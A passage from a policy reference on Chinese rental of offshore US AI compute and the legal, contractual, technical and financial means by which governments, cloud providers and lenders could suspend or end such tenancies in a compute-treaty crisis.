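Analysts usually measure compute in *H100-equivalents*, dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This puts old and new chips on one scale but ignores differences in memory and networking that matter a good deal in training.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, May 2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents of US compute. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American designers sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services left about 16 million, and removing what leading American laboratories use left 11 million. King concluded that about 9 million were available for anyone to rent. The lower bound is the sum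 of the Chinese rentals that journalists and companies had disclosed. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound.

Other estimates are close to a million. ChinaTalk's analysts got theirs from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain quantity to produce a range of results. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put remote access at about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, or 24% of China's AI computing power, according to 정. Before the November rule, the institute forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027 if earlier trends continued. Huxiu also gives a figure of about 1 million, with some 75% in Southeast Asia.

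The agreement among these estimates is less reassuring than it looks because they probably draw on much of the same press coverage and sales data, and could all miss a tenancy that no journalist has discovered. Working backwards from what Chinese companies do with their chips offers a partial check, but the result is sensitive to its assumptions. In ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis, changing the assumed share of China's chips in use at any one time by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents.

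The three tenancies in the table with usable chip counts total at most 23,300 Blackwells, or about 58,000 H100-equivalents, which is around 6% of a million. Adding every chip Megaspeed imported, at one H100-equivalent each, raises the share to just under a fifth. A government relying on newspapers therefore could not name the tenant for most of the computing power it wanted to cut off.

Treaty negotiators could also start from the wrong baseline. Epoch AI, a research group whose chip data others often use, leaves both rented offshore compute and smuggled chips out of its totals for China. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips supply another 22% of China's computing power, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) calculates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Counting those chips as rented would greatly overstate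 what a cut-off could achieve.

### Know-your-customer checks

Know-your-customer checks would require compute providers to identify their customers before serving them, much as banks must. The provider would ask for the customer's name, address and means of payment, compare them with official documents, and trace the company's owners to find who controls it. It would repeat the check when ownership changed, and might have to report certain customers to the government.

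*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) made the case for applying know-your-customer checks to AI. Officials could use such a scheme to get warning of sudden advances and close gaps in export controls. It would also allow more precise restrictions than a ban on buying chips, because a provider can refuse one customer and keep serving the rest.

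The Commerce Department proposed a binding version in January 2024. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, mainly to counter foreign hackers, and the reporting requirement came from Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023.

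The department took comments but never issued a final rule, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In June 2026 cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers or tell the government about them, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2026) thought they probably collected some information anyway, especially on large customers. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that both administrations had proposed such checks, so party politics does not explain the failure very well.

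Even if it had taken effect, the 2024 proposal would probably have missed the best-known rentals. It covered American cloud services and their resellers, whereas Indosat, Datasection and Megaspeed are foreign companies that rent out their own chips. The November 2026 rule reaches further because its duty to investigate customers applies to American chips, whoever owns the data centre. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had argued in February that controls on remote access would need such checks to work.

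A check on a customer depends on how far the operator is willing to look. Datasection's direct customer appears to be an intermediary, and an honest operator could verify that company's papers without learning that Tencent was behind it. Operators also want the rent, which gives them a reason not to look closely. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia has begun to press its partners to meet a 51% quota of non-Chinese customers. The quota makes partners classify their tenants, but it also gives a partner near the limit a reason to accept a doubtful customer's claim to be Singaporean.

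### Missing a tenant and cutting off the wrong one

Each company in a chain is another chance for investigators to make a mistake. Suppose they must identify a reseller, a subsidiary and an ultimate parent, and get each right nine times in ten. If the errors are independent, they get the whole chain right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). On a list of 20 tenancies, about five would contain a mistake.

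Suppose the Shanghai developer from the earlier example rents in Malaysia through a reseller with 30 other customers. Investigators might list the reseller as the tenant, see that its parent is Singaporean and look no further. The developer's training run would then continue through the cut-off, and nobody involved would have any reason to mention it. The run might still be discovered through the building's electricity use, through import records showing more chips than the known tenants could be using, or through an employee who talks to a journalist.

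The first sign that a rival is renting compute could be a new model that its developer should not have been able to train. This is roughly what happened with Moonshot's Kimi K3, when officials began asking about the company's chips after the model was out. A strong model does not prove that its developer rented compute, because the developer could have used smuggled or Chinese chips. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, used about 1,000 Huawei Ascend chips for the later stages of training its V4-Pro model.

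The opposite mistake would be to treat the reseller's whole lease as Chinese and end it, which would also cut off the other 30 customers. Something similar could happen at Datasection, where Tencent reportedly uses a large part of the chips but perhaps not all. If Washington had relied on Nvidia's list of sites to act against Megaspeed, it might have sent orders to two operators who said they had none of Megaspeed's servers.

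Officials could not tell from complaints whether a cut-off had hit the right company, since a developer that was breaking the treaty would protest as much as a hospital that was not. They would have to compare contracts, payment records and ownership papers, and perhaps look at what the machines had been running. The operator has most of this material and could probably correct a simple mistake in a day or two. Identifying a tenant hidden behind an intermediary would take longer, because the operator's records would not name the tenant.

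## Suspending accounts by order or by the provider's choice

Once officials know which company administers a tenant's machines, they can ask it to suspend the tenant's account. Providers routinely suspend customers who stop paying or who send spam from rented machines, and the technical work can take minutes. Finding a legal basis for an order is harder. For years BIS held that US export rules mostly did not apply to cloud services, and in some of the best-known cut-offs the provider had to work out for itself what a sanction required.

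### The steps in a managed cloud

Suppose the provider has to suspend the Shanghai developer from the earlier example, which is training a model on 2,000 accelerators in Malaysia.

In a managed cloud, the provider can revoke the passwords, access keys and temporary tokens that identify the developer's engineers and programs to the system. The engineers can then no longer log in, start jobs or download files. But some tokens stay valid for an hour or more unless the provider cancels them separately, and running programs often have their own credentials. The training run can therefore continue after the engineers lose access, perhaps copying checkpoints to another company's storage.

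To end the run, the provider tells the scheduler to stop the jobs. Schedulers commonly send each job a warning and kill it about 30 seconds later. The developer loses the use of the chips and any progress since the last checkpoint, which is usually little. A run that saves a checkpoint every half-hour loses 15 minutes of work on average, or 500 accelerator-hours out of more than eight million in a six-month lease.

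Blocking the network cuts the machines off from the outside world, so nobody can copy data out. Anything else the developer was running on them, such as a chatbot with paying users, also goes offline.

The provider must then decide what to do with the stored data, which includes the developer's code, training data and checkpoints. It can freeze the data, so that nobody can use it but nothing is lost. It can let the developer download the data for a limited time, which Microsoft's standard terms set at 90 days after a subscription ends, or it can delete everything. A government trying to halt a training run would want the data frozen, because a developer that gets its checkpoints back can resume training wherever it finds more chips. Deletion would make the cut-off hard to reverse, and it can happen by accident. In May 2024 Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an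 Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, and the fund took over a week to restore its services.

The provider should block outside traffic before it does anything the developer would notice. Revoking passwords first would alert the developer while it could still copy its checkpoints elsewhere, and they are small enough to copy quickly. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a full checkpoint might take 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes. Copying it would take just over three hours on a 10-gigabit-per-second connection and less than 20 minutes on a 100-gigabit one. The parameters alone, at two bytes each, would take under half an hour on the slower connection.

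### What changes on bare metal

A bare-metal tenant sets its own passwords on the servers, so its engineers can still log in to them after the provider closes the tenant's account. They do lose the web page where they order and restart machines. The provider can keep them out of the servers by closing the network connections that lead outside the data centre.

The training run would probably continue after the provider disconnected the servers from the internet, because it needs a fast network between the servers but not the internet once the data is in place. The 2,000 accelerators could keep training and saving checkpoints to local disks. If the provider reconnected them a month later, the developer would collect a better model than the one it had lost access to.

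To stop the run, the provider has to turn the servers off through their management computers or shut down the switches that connect them to one another. It could then preserve the checkpoints on its disks. But if the developer encrypted the disks and kept the key, the provider could not read them or tell anyone what the developer had been training, which is what the accusing government would most want to know.

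Freezing the data also costs more on bare metal. Providers normally wipe a server's disks before renting it to the next customer, so to preserve the data they would have to remove the disks or leave the servers idle. At $3 per accelerator-hour, 2,000 idle accelerators would cost $144,000 a day in lost rent.

### Why computing power was not an export

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the EAR applied to cloud computing. The reply, BIS (2009), shaped the industry for nearly two decades. Export rules cover commodities, software and technology. BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity sends its customer none of these, so the service was not subject to the EAR. If the provider also sent the customer controlled software or non-public technical manuals, those would still count as exports.

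BIS also said that a cloud provider was not the exporter of whatever its customers produced, because the customer gets the main benefit of taking the results abroad. On that reasoning, a provider would not be the exporter of an AI model that a Chinese customer trained on its machines and downloaded. In another answer, BIS said that providers did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

BIS even relaxed an existing restriction. Some computers had left the United States under a licence exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, including remotely. The company pointed out that a cloud spreads work over many machines, so nobody could tell whether a given user was on a restricted one. BIS agreed that the bar did not apply in such cases.

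Under the opinion, Americans still needed a licence for any service that they knew would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, and knowledge included awareness that this was highly probable. BIS also warned that the Treasury might require a separate licence for some customers. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the earlier opinion's reasoning to foreigners who use software on an American server without downloading it, even when the software was controlled encryption and the users worked for a foreign government.

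By 2025 BIS was applying the exceptions to AI. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it warned that giving Chinese companies access to advanced chips for training could support weapons programmes or military intelligence, in which case it might require a licence. This reasoning could justify an order against a developer with military customers, but it would be a weak basis for one against a commercial laboratory whose only offence was to exceed a compute cap.

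The November 2026 rule leaves the 2009 opinion in place but bypasses it by regulating the supply of chips to data centres instead of the sale of computing time. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from another law firm, concludes that the rule greatly narrows the old exemption without entirely overturning it. BIS still has no general power to order a cloud company to close an account.

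### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power over remote access by passing the *Remote Access Security Act*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology, and the bill would add remote access to that list. BIS could then require licences for remote access and punish violations, including those by foreign companies. It would first have to write regulations specifying which chips and customers were covered, so the bill would not cut anyone off by itself.

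The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, argued that export controls were only as strong as their weakest link. Another supporter, Michael Baumgartner, said the Commerce Department could require a licence if a Chinese firm wanted to rent a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre, an example close to the cases in this reference. Their speeches are in the Congressional Record (2026).

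Four senators from both parties had already introduced a narrower *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) in December. The differences would matter in a treaty crisis:

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person's | Governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Which items | Anything subject to US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
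| Which services | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure services only |
| Required finding | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| Expiry | None | After ten years |

The required finding could determine whether BIS was able to act in time. In a treaty crisis, officials might know that a tenant was using more chips than the treaty allowed but not know what it was training. They could reasonably say that the run might pose a serious risk. The Senate bill, however, would require them to show that the use of the chips had already demonstrated a risk, for instance by training a model that makes chemical weapons much easier to build. That is only the bill's example, so breaching a compute cap might also count, but the tenant's lawyers would dispute this.

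The Senate bill also leaves a gap for managed clouds. In its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) points out that "infrastructure" covers a tenant that rents bare-metal machines but not the same tenant when it trains on a managed platform. IAPS wants the Senate to include such platforms. Without that change, BIS would have clear authority over bare-metal tenancies but doubtful authority over managed ones, which are technically easier to suspend.

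The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July 2026 and does not appear to have received one since. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defence bill, although an earlier version, introduced in 2024, had stalled in the Senate. Baker McKenzie thought senators might pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block.

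A related proposal would help officials find tenants. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS.

### Emergency sanctions and the Entity List

The US government would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 for an order that takes effect the same day. The act lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat prohibit dealings with foreigners, including providing them with services. Several such emergencies already concern China or foreign hackers, so the president might not need to declare a new one.

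The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most of these sanctions. When it blocks a company, Americans must freeze any of the company's property that they hold and stop doing business with it, usually at once and without warning. A company is also blocked automatically if blocked parties together own at least half of it, so the Shanghai developer could not avoid this by signing through a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore. Cloud services have never been exempt from sanctions as they were from export rules. Morgan Lewis (2012) advised that OFAC would probably object if an American cloud provider served a blocked person at all.

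If Washington blocked a large company such as Tencent to stop one training run, it would also hurt American shareholders, advertisers and game studios. The same law allows a narrower order, such as one forbidding Americans to supply computing services to named developers. OFAC took this approach when it banned certain cloud services to Russia. OFAC can also reverse a restriction quickly by issuing a general licence, which permits a whole class of dealings.

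BIS's Entity List is better known in chip policy but would do less to stop a cloud tenancy. Suppliers need a licence to send a listed company anything subject to the EAR, and listing takes effect quickly. But it restricts goods, software and technology, and under the 2009 opinion computing time was none of these. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company listed since 2019, had been renting access to Nvidia chips it could not buy. The November rule narrows this gap for large tenancies, whether or not the tenant is listed.

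The list has also covered corporate groups less reliably than Treasury sanctions do. In September 2025 BIS extended it to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Weeks later, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended that change for a year. A provider checking a subsidiary has to know which version was in force at the time.

Sanctions also have gaps, because the 1977 law generally binds Americans and American companies, and the operators in the best-documented Chinese rentals are Indonesian, Japanese and British. Washington could threaten to sanction these operators for supporting a blocked company, which would endanger their dollar payments and contracts with American suppliers. The threat might well work, but it takes longer than ordering Microsoft to act.

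Courts can also intervene. In 2020 the Trump administration used the same law to try to stop American companies from hosting TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Two federal judges blocked the ban, largely because Congress had exempted "informational materials" and personal communications from the president's emergency powers. A Chinese developer might claim that its training data and models are informational materials. That argument looks weaker for accelerator time than for a video app, but a court could still agree to hear it.

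### Earlier cut-offs

Governments and providers have cut off access to cloud services several times since 2023. Most cases involved email, office software or storage, so they are better evidence of how companies react to sanctions and public pressure than of how to stop a training run.

| Customer | Trigger | Time until access ended | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian companies | EU ban on business and design software, December 2023 | About three months | None |
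| Russian companies | US ban on certain IT and cloud services, June 2024 | Three months | None |
| Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court | US sanctions, February 2025 | Unclear, at most three months | None known |
| Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner | EU sanctions, 18 July 2025 | Four to ten days | 30 July 2025 |
| A unit of the Israeli military | Press investigation, 6 August 2025 | Seven weeks | None known |

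### Doing more than the law requires

The European Union sanctioned the refiner Nayara mainly because Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49.13% of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported that employees lost Outlook and Teams, and that Nayara complained it could not reach its own data despite having paid in full for its licences. Nayara sued Microsoft. It also arranged temporary communications through the Indian internet company Rediff, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

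The Delhi High Court sent Microsoft formal notice of the case on Monday 28 July, and Microsoft restored everything at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before the hearing. Sources disagree about when the outage began. Rediff (2025) reports that it began on Monday, while the aggregator Particle.news puts it at around 22 July. The earlier date seems more likely because it leaves time to prepare a lawsuit, and it would make the outage about eight days long instead of two. The refinery was also cutting back its operations, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

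In a statement quoted in WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025), Nayara accused Microsoft of acting on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Lawyers call it over-compliance when a company does more than the law demands because it fears a penalty. Microsoft did not answer WorldECR's questions, but it may have had a real legal concern, since its European subsidiaries must obey EU law. Yet Nayara was still under EU sanctions when Microsoft restored the service. The obvious change was that Microsoft would have had to defend its decision to a judge, who closed the case without ruling on it.

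Penalties make it sensible for providers to over-comply. Under American emergency sanctions, the Treasury can fine a company that did not know it was breaking the rules, usually up to twice the value of the transaction. If a provider earns $100 million a year from a tenant and sees a 10% chance that a new sanction covers it, the expected fine could be as high as $20 million, more than two months' rent. The provider would do better to suspend the tenant for a few weeks while its lawyers investigate, unless it expects a larger claim for breach of contract.

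A vague order can have the same effect. In 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that one company needs a licence for something others may do freely. The letter covered the export of two AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals. According to the institute's brief, it referred to sending or taking the models out of the country, but it was unclear whether that included remote use. Anthropic shut off access anyway. In a crisis, Washington could get a similar result from a cloud company with a letter of doubtful legal force, at least until someone challenged it.

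Over-compliance would make a cut-off faster but less accurate. If a government wanted to stop three Chinese training runs, nervous providers might also suspend a Chinese carmaker, a university and a Singaporean company with a Chinese investor. Beijing could then mistake a limited measure for a general embargo. Washington could reduce this risk by naming the targeted customers in the order and stating that it did not affect others.

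### The prosecutor's email

Donald Trump ordered sanctions on the International Criminal Court in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor, was the first person named. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

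Microsoft disputes part of this, saying that it never ceased or suspended its services to the court and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Khan evidently lost the account, but Microsoft's wording does not specify who disconnected it. The court administers its own accounts and could have disconnected Khan's itself, perhaps to protect the rest of its service.

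The sanctions did not settle how a provider had to respond. In June Washington sanctioned four of the court's judges under the same order, and the New York Times reported that their email accounts stayed open. Microsoft told the newspaper it had changed its policies since Khan's case. The dispute alarmed European governments, which had assumed that American software would keep working during a quarrel with Washington.

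Similar uncertainty could do real damage in a treaty crisis. If a Chinese developer's training run stopped in Japan, Beijing would want to know whether Washington or Tokyo had ordered it, or whether a neocloud had suspended the account on its own because its lawyer was alarmed. A public order with a date and a named target would at least settle that question, as would an operator's log of who suspended the account and on whose instructions.

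### Warnings and grace periods

In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry without any government order. On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Microsoft commissioned an outside review, and on 25 September it disabled some of the storage and AI services the ministry unit had been using. Its other contracts with the Israeli military continued, so a provider can stop one use of its cloud without cutting off the customer entirely.

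Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data. An operator could use its billing records in the same way to check on a suspected treaty violator.

The seven-week delay made the suspension much less effective. According to the Guardian, the unit had up to 8,000 terabytes of recordings in the Netherlands and moved them out of the country within days of the first report. Transferring that much data at 100 gigabits per second would take about a week. The trillion-parameter checkpoint described above is more than 500 times smaller, so a developer that learned it was about to be suspended could move the model somewhere safe within a few hours.

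The bans on services to Russia gave customers much more warning. Companies had already taken some steps of their own. Within two weeks of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft had suspended new sales in Russia and Amazon's cloud had stopped accepting new Russian customers, though existing customers largely kept their access. In December 2023 the EU banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to Russian companies, with a grace period for existing contracts until 20 March 2024. Microsoft's Russian distributor told customers to expect suspensions on that date, then said Microsoft had postponed them to the end of the month.

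The United States announced its own ban on 12 June 2024, and it took effect on 12 September. It covered IT consulting for anyone in Russia, and support and cloud services for the same broad types of software. Neither ban targeted rented accelerators. The EU came closer to doing so in October 2025, when it added AI services and high-performance computing to the services that European companies may not supply to Russia.

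Grace periods are reasonable for such bans. A factory that keeps its accounts in someone else's cloud needs time to move them, and its suppliers and employees suffer if it cannot. The purpose was to weaken the Russian economy over years, so three months made little difference. The November 2026 rule similarly gives data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on a large scale 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

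In a treaty crisis, 90 days would be too long, because even a tenant renting only as much compute as INF Tech could complete a substantial training run in that time. An emergency order would have to stop the accelerators at once, although it could give the tenant three months to move its email and payroll.

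## Terminating the contracts behind the accounts

Suspending an account leaves the tenant's contract in force. The provider reserves the tenant's accelerators, usually keeps charging for them, and can restore the account within hours if the accusation proves wrong. Termination ends the tenant's right to the accelerators, so the provider can lease them to another customer, and will probably do so quickly while accelerators are scarce. A tenant that was later cleared would need a new contract at the current price and might wait months for a cluster of the same size.

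Suspension is the better choice for a dispute that negotiators hope to settle in weeks. Termination matters because operators can terminate contracts without any government order. They can rely on grounds their lawyers wrote into the contract years earlier, and their banks can push them to do it.

### What a standard cloud contract allows

Amazon Web Services, or AWS, publishes a standard customer agreement, last updated in June 2026. Tenants that rent thousands of accelerators usually negotiate their own terms, so they may have better protection than this. The standard agreement gives AWS several ways out:

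| Ground for termination | Warning | Access to data afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Any reason | 30 days | 30 days, if the customer has paid its bills |
| Customer's material breach | 30 days to put it right | None guaranteed |
| Risk of liability, fraud or harm to others | Suspension at once, then termination after 30 days, or sooner if the problem has no remedy | None guaranteed |
| The law or a government request | None | None guaranteed |

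The last ground is broad. AWS may terminate immediately to comply with "the law or requests of governmental entities", so an official with no power to order a cut-off could ask for one, and AWS could agree without breaching its contract. AWS has to notify the customer, but an email counts as notice from the moment AWS sends it.

AWS's customers also warrant in the agreement that neither they nor anyone who owns or controls them is on the Entity List, so the list restricts access to computing time more under the agreement than it does by law. If the Commerce Department listed a customer's parent company, the customer would arguably be in breach, and AWS could argue that the customer had no way to remedy it.

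A government that wanted the tenant's checkpoints frozen would have to ask for that separately, because AWS does not promise to keep the data after this kind of termination. Microsoft's standard terms give the customer 90 days to retrieve data, which makes them less useful than AWS's for halting a training run.

The customer bears most of the risk of changes in the law. AWS normally gives 12 months' notice before it withdraws an important function, but not if it has to act sooner to comply with the law. Neither side is liable for failures caused by embargoes or "acts or orders of government", although the customer must still pay what it owes. Most customers pay only for what they use, but those that have reserved capacity have separately committed to buy it.

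A developer that sued for wrongful termination would probably recover little. The agreement caps AWS's liability at what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months, and it excludes lost profits and the value of the customer's data. If the Shanghai developer had rented its 2,000 accelerators from AWS at $3 an hour and lost them after three months, it could claim no more than the roughly $13 million it had paid, even if the unfinished model was worth ten times as much. For customers in the European Union, the cap does not cover wilful misconduct, and a developer might argue that deliberately terminating its contract without proper grounds qualifies.

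The forum for disputing a termination depends on which AWS company signed the contract. Customers of the Malaysian company must arbitrate in Singapore, while those of the Indonesian company use the American Arbitration Association. The Malaysian terms also forbid either side from revealing that a case exists. In a treaty crisis, that secrecy would make it harder to find out whether Washington was behind a termination.

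### Parler's suit against Amazon

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on AWS. On 9 January 2021, three days after supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account at 11:59 p.m. the next day because Parler had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. Parler went offline that night. It sued the next morning and asked a federal judge to make AWS restore the service until the case was decided.

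In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused on 21 January to order AWS to restore Parler's service. Parler's main contractual argument was that AWS owed it 30 days to correct any breach. The judge pointed to the next clause, which let AWS terminate at once whenever it had the right to suspend, and it could suspend for any breach. Parler had not denied that some of the posts broke AWS's rules. AWS insisted that it had only suspended Parler, but the judge thought the difference did not matter at that stage because the contract allowed either step on the same grounds.

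Parler also said it faced extinction. Courts grant this kind of emergency order only if the plaintiff is likely to suffer harm that money cannot repair, and Parler had conceded that damages could cover much of its loss. A Chinese developer would have the same difficulty, since it can put a price on lost accelerator time. Its best reply might be that no payment could restore a lead of several months over its competitors.

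Even if Parler had won, it would have been offline for ten days. An outage that long might satisfy a government trying to halt a training run.

The case offers only limited support for a cut-off. The judge did not decide Parler's underlying claims, and AWS has since narrowed the clause. AWS now generally has to suspend a customer for 30 days before terminating over a breach, unless the breach cannot be fixed. A customer in Parler's position would still go offline on the first night but might keep its contract for another month. A Chinese developer would also probably deny any breach, and exceeding a treaty's compute cap does not by itself violate a cloud contract. AWS would therefore be safer relying on a government request.

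### When one tenant pays most of the rent

Amazon can lose almost any customer without much trouble, but some of the companies that house Chinese tenants cannot. DayOne, based in Singapore, is a colocation company, which rents space to customers who install their own servers. *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克* (杨, 2026) reports that its contracts generally run for 10 to 15 years on *take-or-pay* terms, so customers pay for the capacity they reserve whether or not they use it. This protects DayOne if a tenant loses interest, but probably not if DayOne itself ends the lease.

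One customer supplied 69.4% of DayOne's revenue in 2025 and 69.2% in the first half of 2026. DayOne's prospectus does not name the customer, but *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026) notes that The Information has identified it as ByteDance. Without that customer, DayOne's revenue for the half-year would have fallen from $512 million to about $158 million. Interest on its $4.4 billion of borrowings, at an assumed annual rate of 6%, would have cost about $133 million over the same period, leaving $25 million for all other expenses. DayOne would probably have to renegotiate its debts or find a new tenant quickly.

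Besides stopping a training run, ending the lease would disrupt ByteDance's commercial services. ByteDance has reserved 838 megawatts from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland, and 杨 reports that the capacity is for its video and e-commerce businesses. ByteDance accounts for less than half of DayOne's future contracts, so DayOne's dependence on it should ease.

Nscale, the British neocloud, has also depended heavily on one customer. In 2025 a Singapore unit of ByteDance paid it about $24 million, or 73% of Nscale's $33 million revenue, to use 2,304 Nvidia chips in Norway, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*. Nscale's largest customer supplied 52% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The company expects that share to fall below 20% this year as bigger contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic begin, so it could probably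 survive losing ByteDance.

Operators have already shown that they will drop a smaller tenant. On 24 November 2026, immediately after the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and its units on the Entity List, DayOne began telling its lenders that it would end its contracts with one of those units, Speedmatrix. ChinaTechNews.com's *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reports that Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts in Malaysia. That is enough for about 9,000 accelerators at two kilowatts each, but only 2% of DayOne's capacity in service. Another operator, Bridge Data Centres, had removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February, after the US investigation began.

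No government is reported to have ordered either company to do this. DayOne had commercial reasons, because it hopes to sell shares in the United States and investors would want it to have no links with Megaspeed. Tenants can also leave voluntarily. Moonshot gave up its Indonesian lease the same week Washington announced the November rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

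DayOne promised its banks it would finish within 90 days. That is slow, and ending this kind of lease may not stop the chips at all. Megaspeed owns its servers, so an evicted unit would presumably take them with it. The servers could be running elsewhere a few weeks later, possibly in China.

### The loan freeze of November 2026

On 25 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that banks and investment funds had slowed or paused loans to data-centre operators serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though nobody had reported a cancellation. El Financiero's *¿Se 'enfría' el negocio de la IA?* (2026) carries Bloomberg's story in Spanish, and Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026) summarises it in English.

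| Borrower | Loan sought | Chinese customer | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, Malaysia | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some held off to investigate further |
| Aolani, Singapore | $480 million | ByteDance | Several reassessed the loan |
| Digital Halo, Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined to take part |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | Not named | One fund withdrew |

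Faisal describes only the first three. Another summary, CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资*, mentions the Thai loan, which is probably the fourth because adding it brings the total to $7.75 billion.

"Freeze" is a strong word for this. Bridge's loan makes up about 85% of the total, and its terms were still under negotiation. Data-centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region had raised $36.9 billion in 2026 by 2 December, 45% more than in 2025, according to *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. But according to the same report, Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud that Indosat is developing with Nokia and Nvidia, has not drawn any of the loan of up to $3.1 billion it signed in September. Its banks want to know whether it can legally receive the chips and rent them out, and whether Washington might later withdraw a licence.

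Some bankers were nervous about loans involving chips long before the November rule, while renting chips to Chinese companies was still plainly legal. In January, The Star's *Bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips* (2026) reported that at least nine had privately expressed concern. One Western bank had already refused to finance a Malaysian operator because of a link to China.

### How a lender or an insurer can end a tenancy

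A bank has no contract with the tenant, so it cannot close the tenant's account, but it can make the tenant too expensive for the operator to keep.

The simplest way to block a tenancy is for lenders to withhold money from the operator. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that lenders may require proof of a US licence before an operator can draw funds to buy chips. Without the licence, the operator does not get the chips and the tenancy does not begin. Lenders may also cancel a signed loan that the operator has not yet drawn.

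A lender can influence a tenancy that is already running only if the loan includes a promise that the operator could break. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citigroup and JPMorgan have proposed one for Bridge's new loan. It would make Bridge responsible for complying with US export controls and the Entity List, and a breach could let the banks declare a default. After a default, lenders can usually demand early repayment and, if the borrower cannot pay, take the assets that secure the loan. An operator facing that risk would have a strong reason to remove the tenant first, even if it thought serving the tenant was lawful.

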